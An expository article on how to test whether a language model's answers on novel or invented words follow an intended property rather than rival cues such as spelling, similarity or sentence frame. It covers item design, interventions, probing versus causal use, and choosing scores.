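# Testing whether a language model's behaviour on new items follows the intended property

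## What it means for a model to follow a property

Language models regularly give correct answers about words they have never seen, but they can reach a correct answer in more than one way. English speakers choose between *a* and *an* by the sound that begins the next word, which is why they say *an hour* and *a university*. A model that writes *an* before an unfamiliar word may be using that sound, or it may be using the word's first letter. Both lead to the same choice for most English words, so only exceptions such as *hour* reveal the difference. Telling such cases apart is a problem for anyone who evaluates language models, and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them.

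The *property* is the feature of an item that the intended rule uses to decide the answer, here whether the word begins with a vowel sound. A *rival cue* is anything else that could produce the same answers. Here it is spelling, and in other cases it could be a word's frequency, its likeness to known words, or the sentence around it. A *novel item* is a word, token or entity that was absent from the training data for the behaviour under test. For example, if a researcher teaches a model a new behaviour from a few hundred examples, even an ordinary word counts as novel if it was not among them.

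### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each token has an *embedding*, a vector that is learned during training and is the same in every sentence. The model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector at every position, called the *hidden state*. Hidden states depend on context because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. For example, the hidden states at *bank* will differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, even though the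 embedding of *bank* is the same in both.

The last step turns a hidden state into probabilities. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, write it out for the kind of model in general use. The final hidden state, after some rescaling, gives each token *x* a score $s_x$, and a function called softmax converts the scores:

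$$P(x) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{\sum_y e^{s_y}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the score for *an* is one point higher than the score for *a*, *an* is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other tokens' scores are.

There are several ways to read an answer off these probabilities. One is to take the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Kim and Lee subtract the probability of *a* from that of *an*, so a positive number means a preference for *an*. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, counts an item as correct if the right answer has a higher log-probability than a single wrong one, the *foil*. Such a two-way choice is convenient, but it can count an answer as correct even if the model would hardly ever write it. This happens,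 for example, if the right answer has a probability of 2 per cent, the foil 1 per cent and unrelated words the other 97.

### The test with invented words

The usual way to rule out memorisation is to test with invented words. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two of the animals and had them finish a sentence about them. Linguists now call this the wug test. A child who gives *witches* as the plural of *witch* may have memorised it, but a child who gives *gutches* for the invented word *gutch* has never heard the answer, so must have got it some other way.

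The invented-word test carries over to language models with little change. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tells the model that a sottle appeared in the garden yesterday and another one today, then asks for the word for two of them. The invented words are real ones with the first consonant changed, such as *bocket* and *rospital*. A model is unlikely to have stored the plural of *rospital*, but it could copy the ending from *hospital*, which is one letter away and has a common plural, without having learned a rule. It could also have learned to add an *s* to any noun at the end of a sentence containing *two*.

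A novel item rules out recall of that item, but not the other shortcuts. Berko noticed an example of this in her own materials. The English plural has three spoken forms: an *s* sound after *bik*, a *z* sound after *wug*, and an extra syllable after *gutch*. Berko points out that a child can say both *biks* and *wugs* correctly without knowing which plural sound goes with which ending. English does not allow a *z* sound straight after a *k*, or an *s* sound straight after a *g*, in the same cluster of consonants. A child who follows this general sound pattern needs to know only that plurals end in some sort of hiss to get both words right.

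English permits either an *s* or a *z* sound after a vowel or after *l*, *n* or *r*, as in *hence* and *hens*. The child therefore has a real choice only on words with these endings, such as Berko's invented *lun* and *tor*. The coarse rule and the full rule give the same answers on *wug* and *bik*, so testing more words of that kind would not show which rule the child follows.

### Four endings and three models

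An invented language makes the problem easier to handle than English does. Suppose that every noun in it takes one of four endings according to the shape of the thing it names:

| Shape | Ending |
|---|---|
| flat | *-ka* |
| long | *-mi* |
| round | *-to* |
| hollow | *-su* |

A researcher trains a model on hundreds of these nouns, then introduces a new one, *pelm*, in a sentence that implies its shape by describing someone sliding a pelm under a door. The model has to supply the ending. The researcher compares the probabilities of the four endings (assume each is a single token) and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. A pelm is flat, so the right answer is *pelm-ka*.

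Suppose the researcher counts either *-ka* or *-mi* as correct for anything flat or long, and either *-to* or *-su* as correct for anything round or hollow. This gives *coarsened accuracy*, the share of answers that fall in the right group when distinct answers are grouped together. Researchers can easily do this by accident when a scoring script merges the answers, or when the foil always comes from the other group.

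We can compare three hypothetical models on this test. The *four-shape model* distinguishes all four shapes and gives the ending that goes with each. The *two-group model* only distinguishes flat and long things from round and hollow ones. For a pelm, it puts roughly equal probability on *-ka* and *-mi*, and incidental features of the noun determine which is more likely. The *constant model* ignores shape and always answers *-ka*, because flat nouns were the most common in training.

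The lazy score cannot distinguish the four-shape model from the two-group model, because both always give an answer from the right group. The constant model's score depends on which nouns are in the test. If most of them are flat or long, the model will score well despite having learned nothing about shape.

### A claim about what would have happened

These models differ partly in how they would answer in cases that have not been tested. *Property-sensitive generalisation* is behaviour on novel items that would change as the rule predicts if the property changed and nothing else did. The claim that a model generalises this way is therefore counterfactual. For example, if the model has given an answer for a pelm, which is flat, the claim is about the answer it would have given had the pelm been round.

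Suppose the pelm rolls off a table, so that it is round. The four-shape model switches from *-ka* to *-to*, the two-group model switches to either *-to* or *-su*, and the constant model doesn't change. Now suppose instead that someone winds the pelm around a post, so that it is long. The four-shape model switches to *-mi*, but the two-group model need not change, because flat and long are in the same group. A researcher who tested only changes from flat to round would see both models respond and might conclude that both follow shape. Sensitivity is always to a particular contrast, and the two-group model is sensitive only to the contrast between groups.

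The condition that nothing else changed is hard to meet. Replacing a pelm that slides with a pelm that rolls changes the verb as well as the shape, so a model that had only learned to put *-to* after nouns near the word *roll* would pass. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state, made to see what happens to the answer. It tests the property well only if everything else that was meant to stay the same does.

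*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) divides the properties of an input into those that causally determine the correct answer and those that only accompany it. In *the chicken crosses the road*, the grammatical number of the subject determines the form of the verb. Adding the phrase *a genus of apes* after *orangutans* doesn't affect the verb, so a competent speaker still writes *are*.

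Whether a property is determining or incidental depends on the task. Grammatical number determines the verb's form, but it has no bearing on whether orangutans are primates. Davies and colleagues define a model's competence at a task as its agreement with a causal model of that task when an experimenter intervenes on the properties. The model's answer should therefore change when a determining property changes and stay the same when an incidental one does. In the example of the four endings, the model should still use *-ka* when the colour or the noun's spelling changes.

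### Correlated, readable, used

Discussions of what a model "knows" often run together three statements that need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model follows a property if its answers correlate with it. Over the tested nouns, *-ka* goes with flat things, *-to* with round ones, and so on. A score on a set of items measures this correlation, but other cues can also produce it. If every flat noun on the list ended in a vowel, a model that used only the final letter could match the shapes perfectly.

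A different statement is that the property is *readable* from the internal state. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from a hidden state. The underlying idea is that one variable can carry information about another, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure, mutual information:

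$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average surprise at learning a variable's value. If the four shapes are equally common, shape has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning that a thing is in the flat-or-long group leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so a hidden state that carried only the group would carry 1 of the 2 bits. Yetman notes that the measure is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. It measures the association between them but doesn't show what the model does with the information.

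Most people care about whether the computation *uses* the property to reach the answer. Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who steers by the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, and someone who mops up spilled milk with it uses neither. Yetman adds that use does not guarantee success. A traveller who consistently lines the compass rose up backwards will get lost in a reliable way, but he is still using the map. Much like him, a model that swapped the endings for round and hollow things would use the property and still give wrong answers.

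A model can easily contain information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The two-group model may well encode all four shapes in its hidden states, because it needs them to predict other words, such as "roll" near "ball" and "pour" near "jug". A probe would then find the four shapes, even though the model's choice of ending depends only on the group. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with clearly stating that a probe's accuracy shows that a property can be extracted, but is no evidence either way about whether the model relies on it. The claim that a property is readable also needs a check. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word type a random behaviour and tested whether a probe could learn that too. If it can, some of its success on the real property may come from memorising.

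*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) separates the question of what information is present in a model from the question of what information the model uses, and recommends asking both. To answer the second, an experimenter has to change the information inside the model and watch the output. The experimenter can still make a mistake that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which is to confuse causal relevance with causal role. Scrambling the hidden state of *pelm* will probably make the ending wrong, which shows that something in the state matters. It could be the shape, but it could equally be the fact that *pelm* is a noun and takes an ending at all. To show that the model uses *shape*, the experimenter has to change flat to round in the hidden state and find that the ending changes from *-ka* to *-to*.

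### What a verdict is for

Researchers cannot test a model on every noun. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from the general problem that a language task has too many possible inputs to test, and that the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in the test. Knowing how the model gets its answers supports predictions about untested items. For the next hollow thing, the four-shape model will give *-su*, the two-group model will give *-su* or *-to* with roughly equal probability, and the constant model will give *-ka*. Past scores alone support none of these predictions unless the new item resembles the old ones in the features that affect the model's answer.

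Huang and colleagues describe a common assumption behind this hope, that a model will generalise successfully if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. Taken strictly, this seems doubtful in both directions. A model can get many new items right by using a patchwork of rival cues, as Berko's *wug* and *bik* show for the coarse plural rule. And a model that uses shape when one short sentence describes the object might fall back on *-ka* when the description runs to a page, even though it has the correct mechanism. A useful verdict therefore includes the range it covers, such as "shape decides the ending, for concrete nouns that a single sentence describes". A hollow object that takes a page to describe is outside that range until someone tests such cases.

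## Building new items that separate the property from other cues

A new item is informative only if the intended rule and its rivals predict different answers for it. *Wug* was new to every child Berko tested, but it couldn't show who knew the full plural rule, because the coarse rule also gives *wugs*. Researchers can work out what each rule predicts before they run the model, then choose items on which the predictions differ.

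### From a rule to a table of predictions

The researcher first writes the rule down precisely enough that two people would apply it the same way. In the invented language, a noun takes *-ka*, *-mi*, *-to* or *-su* depending on whether the thing it names is flat, long, round or hollow. This rule does not settle which ending to use for a coin, which is both flat and round, or a pipe, which is both long and hollow. The researcher has to add a clause that covers such cases or leave them out of the test.

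Next comes a list of everything else that could produce the right endings:

- The model may have a default answer. Flat nouns were the most common in training, so *-ka* is a decent guess for any noun.
- Similarity to a known noun may decide. If *pelb* takes *-ka*, the model may give *pelm* the same ending because the two words look alike.
- A single feature of the spelling may be enough, for example if most nouns for round things happened to end in a vowel.
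- The sentence frame may give the answer away. If *slide* mostly appeared with flat things, it predicts *-ka* no matter what is sliding.
- The model may copy. If another noun in the prompt already carries *-mi*, the model may repeat that ending.

Suppose the training nouns included *pelb*, which is flat, and *dorn*, which is long. Suppose also that *slide* mostly went with flat things and *roll* with round ones, and that every test prompt contains some other noun with its ending attached. We can then fill in a prediction for each new noun (leaving out the single spelling feature to keep the table small):

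| New noun | Shape | Default | Closest known noun | Verb | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pelm*, flat, slides | *-ka* | *-ka* | *-ka* | *-ka* | *-ka* |
| *dorv*, round, rolls | *-to* | *-ka* | *-mi* | *-to* | *-su* |
| *pelv*, hollow, slides | *-su* | *-ka* | *-ka* | *-ka* | *-mi* |
| *dorb*, long, rolls | *-mi* | *-ka* | *-mi* | *-to* | *-to* |

*Pelm* does not separate any of the explanations, although a few items like it are worth keeping to check that the model can do the task at all. *Pelv* is much better, because only shape predicts *-su*, but if the model answers *-ka*, three explanations remain. Adding *dorv* solves this, because each of the five columns gives a different pair of answers for the two nouns. One noun could not do this alone, since four endings can separate at most four explanations.

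The two-group model from the earlier example has no column because it doesn't predict one particular ending for each noun. It picks the right group and then gets the ending right about half the time. It would get both *dorv* and *pelv* right one time in four, and ten such nouns in a row about one time in a thousand. Ruling out a coarser version of the property therefore takes many items, however well the researcher chooses each one.

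Sometimes the property and a rival cue occur together so often in real language that few items separate them. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) addresses this problem in sentences such as *airplanes have wings* and *airplanes carry passengers*. People accept that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but are less willing to say that airplanes carry passengers because they are airplanes. Properties of the first sort also tend to be more prevalent, so a model could separate the two sorts by prevalence alone. Participants rated the prevalence of each property in 208 statements, and the researchers then controlled for it statistically. The apparent distinction largely disappeared in BERT, GPT-2 and four other early models, was barely detectable in GPT-3.5, and remained clear in GPT-4. This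 correction is useful when a researcher can't build better items, but it only works for rival cues that someone has thought to measure.

### Similarity and rules

Similarity to known words is hard to rule out as an explanation because every invented word resembles some known word. Researchers long took a model's consistent handling of regular grammar on new words as a sign that it had learned rules. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* that analogy with stored words predicts the same answers in regular cases. So they chose a less regular part of English, the nouns formed from adjectives with *-ity* or *-ness*, such as *availability* and *selfishness*.

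They studied GPT-J, an early open model whose training text is public. They fitted two kinds of cognitive model to the word pairs in that text. One learns rules about word endings, and the other compares a new word with stored examples. Each had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence. They then gave GPT-J and the cognitive models 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings.

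All four versions agreed with GPT-J equally often on adjectives in *-able* (89.3 per cent of the time) and *-ish* (99.7 per cent), so these regular endings, like *pelm*, could not distinguish between the explanations. The predictions differed only for adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, which English speakers turn into nouns with both *-ity* and *-ness*. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule models predict *-ity* because that is the usual choice after *-tive*. But *pepulative* looks like *manipulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for *manipulativity*. The analogy model that counts every occurrence therefore predicts *-ness*, which GPT-J also chose.

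Across all the invented adjectives, that analogy model matched GPT-J best, at 68.8 per cent for *-ive* and 70.3 per cent for *-ous*. The rule models scored between 61 and 66 per cent, so the lead is fairly modest, and for *-ive* the better rule model was not significantly worse. GPT-J also differed from the best analogy model on about 30 per cent of its choices for these endings, so a third explanation may fit better than either rules or analogy.

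Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule even for the regular endings. They base this on GPT-J being more confident about derived nouns that occur over a hundred times in its training text than about those that occur ten times or fewer. A rule that applies regardless of the individual word doesn't predict this difference. However, the comparison covers only words that GPT-J had seen. A model could store those words and still apply a rule to a new adjective in *-ish*. The invented adjectives in *-ish* don't show which explanation is right, because both predict *-ness*.

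A researcher who designs both the rule and the items can make similarity predict the wrong answer every time. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) did this with rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the correct answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training.

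Changing any single cell flips the answer under this rule. Of the seven patterns that remain, three differ from the hidden one in one cell and have the opposite answer. Three differ in two cells and have the same answer, and one differs in all three and has the opposite answer. Suppose a predictor lets each known pattern vote with a weight *w* that never increases with the number of differing cells. The net vote for the right answer is then

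$$-3w(1) + 3w(2) - w(3) \le 0$$

because *w*(1) is at least as large as *w*(2) and no weight is negative. Similarity never favours the right answer, so a model that gives it consistently must be doing something else. Gray's small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) recovered the hidden pattern in 47 of 60 longer training runs, which covered six of the eight patterns. In shorter runs over all eight, only 8 of 80 succeeded. The models could learn the missing answer indirectly, because a wrong value in one row caused errors in later rows, where they did receive feedback. The experiment proves that a transformer can go beyond similarity, but not that language models usually do.

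Recent evidence from English is less encouraging. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and language models an invented verb, *blork*. The training sentences were all active, like *The ___ has always blorked the ___*. Four nouns could fill the first gap, and four others could fill the second. The test included passive sentences, in which the one doing the blorking comes last, after *by*. A learner that only knew which nouns come first would wrongly put those nouns first in the passive sentences too.

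The rival cue was similarity to a known verb, which Wilson and Frank varied through their choice of nouns. In one experiment, white things blorked red things, which fits no English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits rarer verbs such as *shelter*. In the last, people blorked drinks, so a learner could treat *blork* as another word for *drink*. In the experiments with colours and buildings, people did about as well on passives as on actives, while every language model did worse on passives. The models succeeded only when *blork* could have a meaning like that of an existing verb. This is good evidence that they relied on similarity to known verbs, but the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the leading models, which have far more, may behave differently.

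### Four kinds of novel item

A researcher can make an item new in several ways, and each excludes different rival cues.

Held-out real words are the most natural choice. A researcher who controls all the training data can easily guarantee that a word was absent. With a model that someone else trained, the best option is usually to choose rare words. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek inflection, does this with word counts from film subtitles. It gives priority to words that occur at most once per million, and only 8 of its 500 nouns, adjectives and verbs are common. This makes recall less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a billion words of Greek training data could contain a one-in-a-million word a thousand times.

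Invented strings rule out recall of the item more reliably, provided that someone checks that they are absent from the training data. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that neither their invented adjectives nor the two possible nouns for each occurred in GPT-J's training text. But the model still splits an invented string into familiar pieces, and the string may look like a real word, even one from another language. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) used a program that invents English-like words, and it produced *cokol*, which is close to *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon. Some of the paper's invented names also made the model's predictions erratic.

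Invented words can also make a model look worse than it is. *MORFES* cites earlier work which found that language models asked to inflect an invented word sometimes return the inflected form of a common real word instead. This error doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the rule. Pantelidou and colleagues reduced the differences between their invented words by balancing them for grammatical gender and syllable count and putting them all in the same sentence frame, so the frame can't cause differences between items. It can still favour one answer for every item, so it also helps to test several frames. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* includes 80 items in sentence patterns absent from training, as well as items whose foil is as frequent as the right answer.

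Testing a model on real words and on invented words can lead to opposite conclusions about it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares five model designs trained on verbs, some of which have an irregular stem pattern. Raising the share of irregular verbs in training improved the models' results on real verbs but worsened every design's results on 15 invented verbs. On the invented verbs, the two best designs fell from 48–49 per cent to 37–42 per cent as that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent. A researcher who tested only real verbs would have concluded that more examples of the pattern help a model to generalise it.

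Another option is to add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train its embedding on a few sentences. Because the model doesn't receive a token's letters as input, the new token has no familiar pieces or lookalikes. However, the embedding can pick up anything the training sentences have in common. If they all describe a flat thing with the verb *slide*, the embedding may encode that the noun goes with *slide* rather than that the thing is flat. The training must also change the embedding, since its random starting values contain no information about shape.

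Researchers can also construct a token's embedding directly. Kim and Lee made tokens whose embeddings differ only along the one direction that encodes the sound relevant to *a* and *an*. If the model's choice of article changes between two such tokens, neither frequency nor the rest of the embedding can explain it. However, a direction estimated from ordinary words could partly encode the first letter, unless exceptions like *hour* and *university* help determine it. A constructed embedding may also be unlike any real token's, in which case the model's behaviour on it may not carry over to real words.

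### Swapping the property, then a rival cue

Well-chosen items show which explanation fits a set of answers. Changing one item in a controlled way more directly tests the counterfactual claim behind property-sensitive generalisation, which is that the model would respond differently if the property were different.

Replacing *slide* with *roll* would change the verb as well as the shape, so it is better to keep all the words and change which object they describe. For example, *the pelm is flat and the dorv is round* becomes *the pelm is round and the dorv is flat*, which contains the same words equally often. A model that follows shape should change the ending of *pelm* from *-ka* to *-to*. So would a model that uses the first shape word after *pelm*, but in *the pelm on the flat dorv is round* that model would produce *-ka*, while a model that follows shape should produce *-to*. If a swap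 has to replace a word, the new one should have about the same frequency and number of tokens.

The opposite swap changes a rival cue and keeps the property the same. The pelm stays flat while the researcher changes its name, the verb or the ending of another noun in the prompt, so the answer should still be *-ka*. Both kinds of swap are necessary. The constant model would pass every test in which only a rival cue changes, because it never changes its answer. A model that changes its answer whenever the prompt changes might do well when the property changes, but it would fail when only a rival cue does.

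Gray combines the two in a second experiment, this time with arithmetic. The model receives five whole numbers, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*. Two hidden operators connect the first four, so that

$$(a \;\text{op}_1\; b) \;\text{op}_2\; c = d$$

The model has to name both operators and then apply the second one to the intermediate result and *u*. Most of the seven possible operators compare two numbers bit by bit in binary. XOR gives a 1 where exactly one number has a 1, OR where at least one does, AND where both do, and NOR where neither does.

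Take the numbers 5, 3, 34 and 38. XOR turns 5 and 3 into 6, and OR turns 6 and 34 into 38. We can change the numbers so that one operator has to change and the other stays the same (in each row below, only one pair of operators fits):

| Change | *a*, *b* | *c*, *d* | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, 3 | 34, 38 | XOR | OR |
| new *c* and *d* | 5, 3 | 18, 41 | XOR | NOR |
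| new *a* and *b* | 14, 7 | 34, 38 | AND | OR |

Gray applied such substitutions to 200 examples whose operators were XOR and OR. The model named the new operator 77 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the operator. When *a* and *b* changed, it kept the second operator 94 to 100 per cent of the time. Gray calls this result a double dissociation, meaning that one change affects one outcome but not another, while a different change does the reverse. The result rules out a model that simply becomes less reliable when its input changes, because such a model would get worse at both operators together.

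A cruder version of the test replaces one input with a random number. A new *a* or *b* changed the model's first operator 62 to 74 per cent of the time, and a new *c* or *d* changed the second 69 to 79 per cent of the time. A new *u* changed either operator in at most 3 per cent of cases. *u* is a good negative control because the final calculation requires it but naming the operators does not. Random replacement shows only that an answer depends on an input, while the substitution test also checks that the answer changes to the one the rule predicts.

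The test gives limited evidence about novel items, because nearly all the substituted examples used pairs of operators from training. Gray trained each model on 48 of the 49 possible pairs. On the remaining pair, accuracy averaged 42 per cent and ranged from 9 to 73 per cent, depending on which pair was left out. The similarity-based methods that Gray tried did much worse, and the best of them reached only 18 per cent on its easiest pair. Even when a model depends on the right inputs, it can still get many new combinations wrong.

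### Controlling the rivals throughout an experiment

*Latent Taxonomies* shows how many rival cues an experimenter may have to control at once. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a language model that learns a fact about one thing will extend it to other things of the same kind. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree. Entities in the same pair shared six properties, entities in neighbouring pairs shared four, and the rest shared two. The categories had no names, so a model could infer them only from the shared properties. The researchers mixed sentences about the entities into the ordinary training text of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

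One entity also received an extra property, the probe. For example, the model might learn that *bisder chubbles bragely*. The test was whether it would extend this to the other member of the pair, *ruper*, which had never appeared with that property. Each of the six entities outside the pair received an extra property of its own, as a control. The score compares how readily the model gives *ruper* the probe property and the controls:

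$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\right)$$

Here *E* is the entity being tested, *P* is the probe property and *C* is the set of control properties. *F* is a set of sentence templates, and *f*(*E*) is a template with the entity's name filled in. Sobotka and colleagues call this difference the *induction advantage*. If the average log-probability is −4 for the probe and −6 for the controls, the advantage is 2, so the probe is about seven times as probable as a typical control.

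Because each extra property appeared with exactly one entity, the probe and the controls were equally familiar. Other cues were harder to remove. The researchers first compared whole phrases, but the results were unstable, partly because of names like *cokol*. They then gave the probe and the controls the same verb and compared only the adverbs after it, as in *ruper chubbles bragely* and *ruper chubbles rourly*. The adverbs had the same number of tokens, so length could not favour any of them, and no two began with the same token. Ten of the twelve test templates were absent from training, so the results are hard to explain by memorised sentences. Each of the three runs used an entirely new vocabulary.

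The models extended the probe property to the other member of the pair more readily than they extended the controls. Removing the shared properties from training made this difference disappear, which is strong evidence that the shared properties caused it. However, the design doesn't separate category from similarity, because entities in the same category also had the most properties in common.

With the same amount of invented text, larger models had a smaller induction advantage, even though they memorised the facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that storing each fact quickly reduces the need to group the entities. Models with more ordinary training beforehand generally had a larger advantage. Once training on the invented sentences stopped, both recall of the facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps.

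They also found that a few examples in the prompt could override the categories from training. The example sentences in a test prompt may therefore determine the model's answer if they happen to group the entities differently from training.

### When a model recognises the class but doesn't use it

A model may fail on invented words because it doesn't recognise which class they belong to, or because it recognises the class but doesn't use it. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested for both causes using English adjectives like *asleep* and *afraid*, which speakers avoid putting before a noun. People say *the cat that was asleep* but rarely *the asleep cat*. Meaning can't be the whole reason, since *the sleeping cat* is fine.

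The researchers paired each such adjective with a near-synonym to hold meaning roughly constant, then replaced both with invented words. *Asleep* and *sleeping* became *asneld* and *blelming*. Most of the seven models chose between a sentence with the adjective before the noun and one with the adjective in a clause after it. Three models also had to sort the invented words into restricted and ordinary adjectives. The table shows how often people and those three models put each type of adjective before the noun:

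| | *asleep* type | Synonym | *asneld* type | Invented synonym | Invented words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% | 38 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% | 40 of 40 |

The models avoided *the asleep cat* much as people do, but not *the asneld cat*, even though they classified the invented words almost perfectly. Bonial and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the class but don't apply its restriction to new members. The information is available to the models, as with the earlier property that a probe can read, but it has no visible effect on their choices.

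The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from a 2011 experiment in which people produced their own sentences, whereas the models chose between two written options. The test also had only 40 items, so GPT-5.4's apparent preference for *the asneld cat* amounts to four items. The absence of the human pattern is a firmer finding. The invented words are not perfectly matched either, because *blelming* has a familiar ending and *asneld* doesn't.

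The sentence frame also caused a problem. For two other models, the researchers took the less surprising sentence as the model's choice. With familiar adjectives, the models almost always chose the version with the extra clause, for both *asleep* and *sleeping*, because its additional words made the adjective easier to predict. This made it look as if the models treated both types the same, but putting the adjective before the noun raised surprise considerably more for the *asleep* type than for its synonyms.

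A further experiment used verbs. English speakers say *sell me the box*, but they say *push the box to me* rather than *push me the box*. The same three models read four sentences that made the meaning of an invented verb clear, and they correctly classified every invented verb as a verb of giving or moving. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini also used the distinction to some extent when they chose a sentence, though less than with real verbs. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose each construction exactly half the time, even for real verbs. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would get the same result.

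Some models can use the class of a new word to choose between sentences. When the context established that a *glempkit* was a container, people strongly preferred *he sipped the glempkit*, meaning its contents, to a sentence that treated an invented substance as a container. Qwen3-32B shared this preference on 85 per cent of items and GPT-5.4 on 75 per cent, although several smaller models were close to chance. Bonial and colleagues think this result differs from the one for *asleep* because of the evidence available during training. A model can learn what *sip* means from sentences that contain it, but the restriction on *asleep* shows up only as an absence of sentences like *the asleep cat*.

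Bonial and colleagues also report a later test of this idea by Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), who changed the training data. On one account of how people learn, hearing *make the rabbit disappear* teaches them not to say *disappear the rabbit*. When Wang and colleagues removed *make ... disappear* sentences for particular verbs, the models became less likely to accept the wrong form, whereas this account predicts they would become more likely to. Training on the correct sentences had apparently made the models more likely to accept the incorrect ones.

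## Choosing a score that does not hide the failure

Even a well-chosen item can distinguish two explanations only if the score treats their answers differently. *Pelv*, the hollow thing that slides, takes *-su* under the full shape rule, while the two-group model gives it *-to* about half the time. A score that accepts both endings marks the two-group model correct every time, however many nouns like *pelv* are tested.

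### How the scores are related

Suppose a test has *N* items and *K* possible answers. For item *i*, let $y_i$ be the right answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. Let *c* be the map that takes each answer to its group, so that *c*(*-ka*) = *c*(*-mi*) and *c*(*-to*) = *c*(*-su*). *K-way accuracy* is the share of answers that are exactly right, and coarsened accuracy is the share that fall in the right group:

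$$A_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] \qquad\qquad A_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(\hat{y}_i) = c(y_i)]$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Within-group accuracy*, $A_w$, is the share of exactly right answers among those that already fall in the right group. Every exactly right answer is also in the right group. So if $n_c$ answers fall in the right group and $n_K$ of them are exactly right, then

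$$A_K = \frac{n_K}{N} = \frac{n_c}{N} \times \frac{n_K}{n_c} = A_c \times A_w$$

Within-group accuracy is at most 1, so coarsened accuracy is never lower than K-way accuracy. The two are equal only if the model never gives a wrong answer from the correct group.

Word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, gives a real example. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) scores the same hard items against a fine and a coarse list of meanings. Accuracy is about 65 per cent on the fine list and 87 to 89 per cent on the coarse one. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that models with the right broad meaning also had the right fine meaning about three times in four. The paper attributes the difference to the fine labels rather than the models, and any low K-way score could have the same cause.

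### What a model without the distinction would score

Suppose a researcher tests the two-group model on 200 new nouns, 50 of each shape. It puts 190 of them in the right group, so its coarsened accuracy is 95 per cent. It has no basis for choosing between the two endings in a group, so it gets about half of those 190 exactly right. Its K-way accuracy is therefore about 95 out of 200, or 47.5 per cent.

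Researchers often compare a *K*-way score with 1/*K*, the score for blind guessing, which is 25 per cent here. The two-group model scores more than seven standard errors above that. This is excellent evidence that it has learned something about shape, but it can't distinguish flat things from long ones. To show that it makes the finer distinction, a model has to score higher within each group than one that has learned only the groups. That baseline is 50 per cent for a group of two endings and a third for a group of three.

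The standard error of the within-group score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{190}} \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6 percentage points. The two-group model will therefore usually score between 43 and 57 per cent within groups, and a model needs about 109 right answers out of 190 to fall outside that range. Weak knowledge is hard to detect with so few nouns. A model that picks the right ending 55 per cent of the time will on average be only 1.4 standard errors above 50 per cent. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 800 nouns in the right group.

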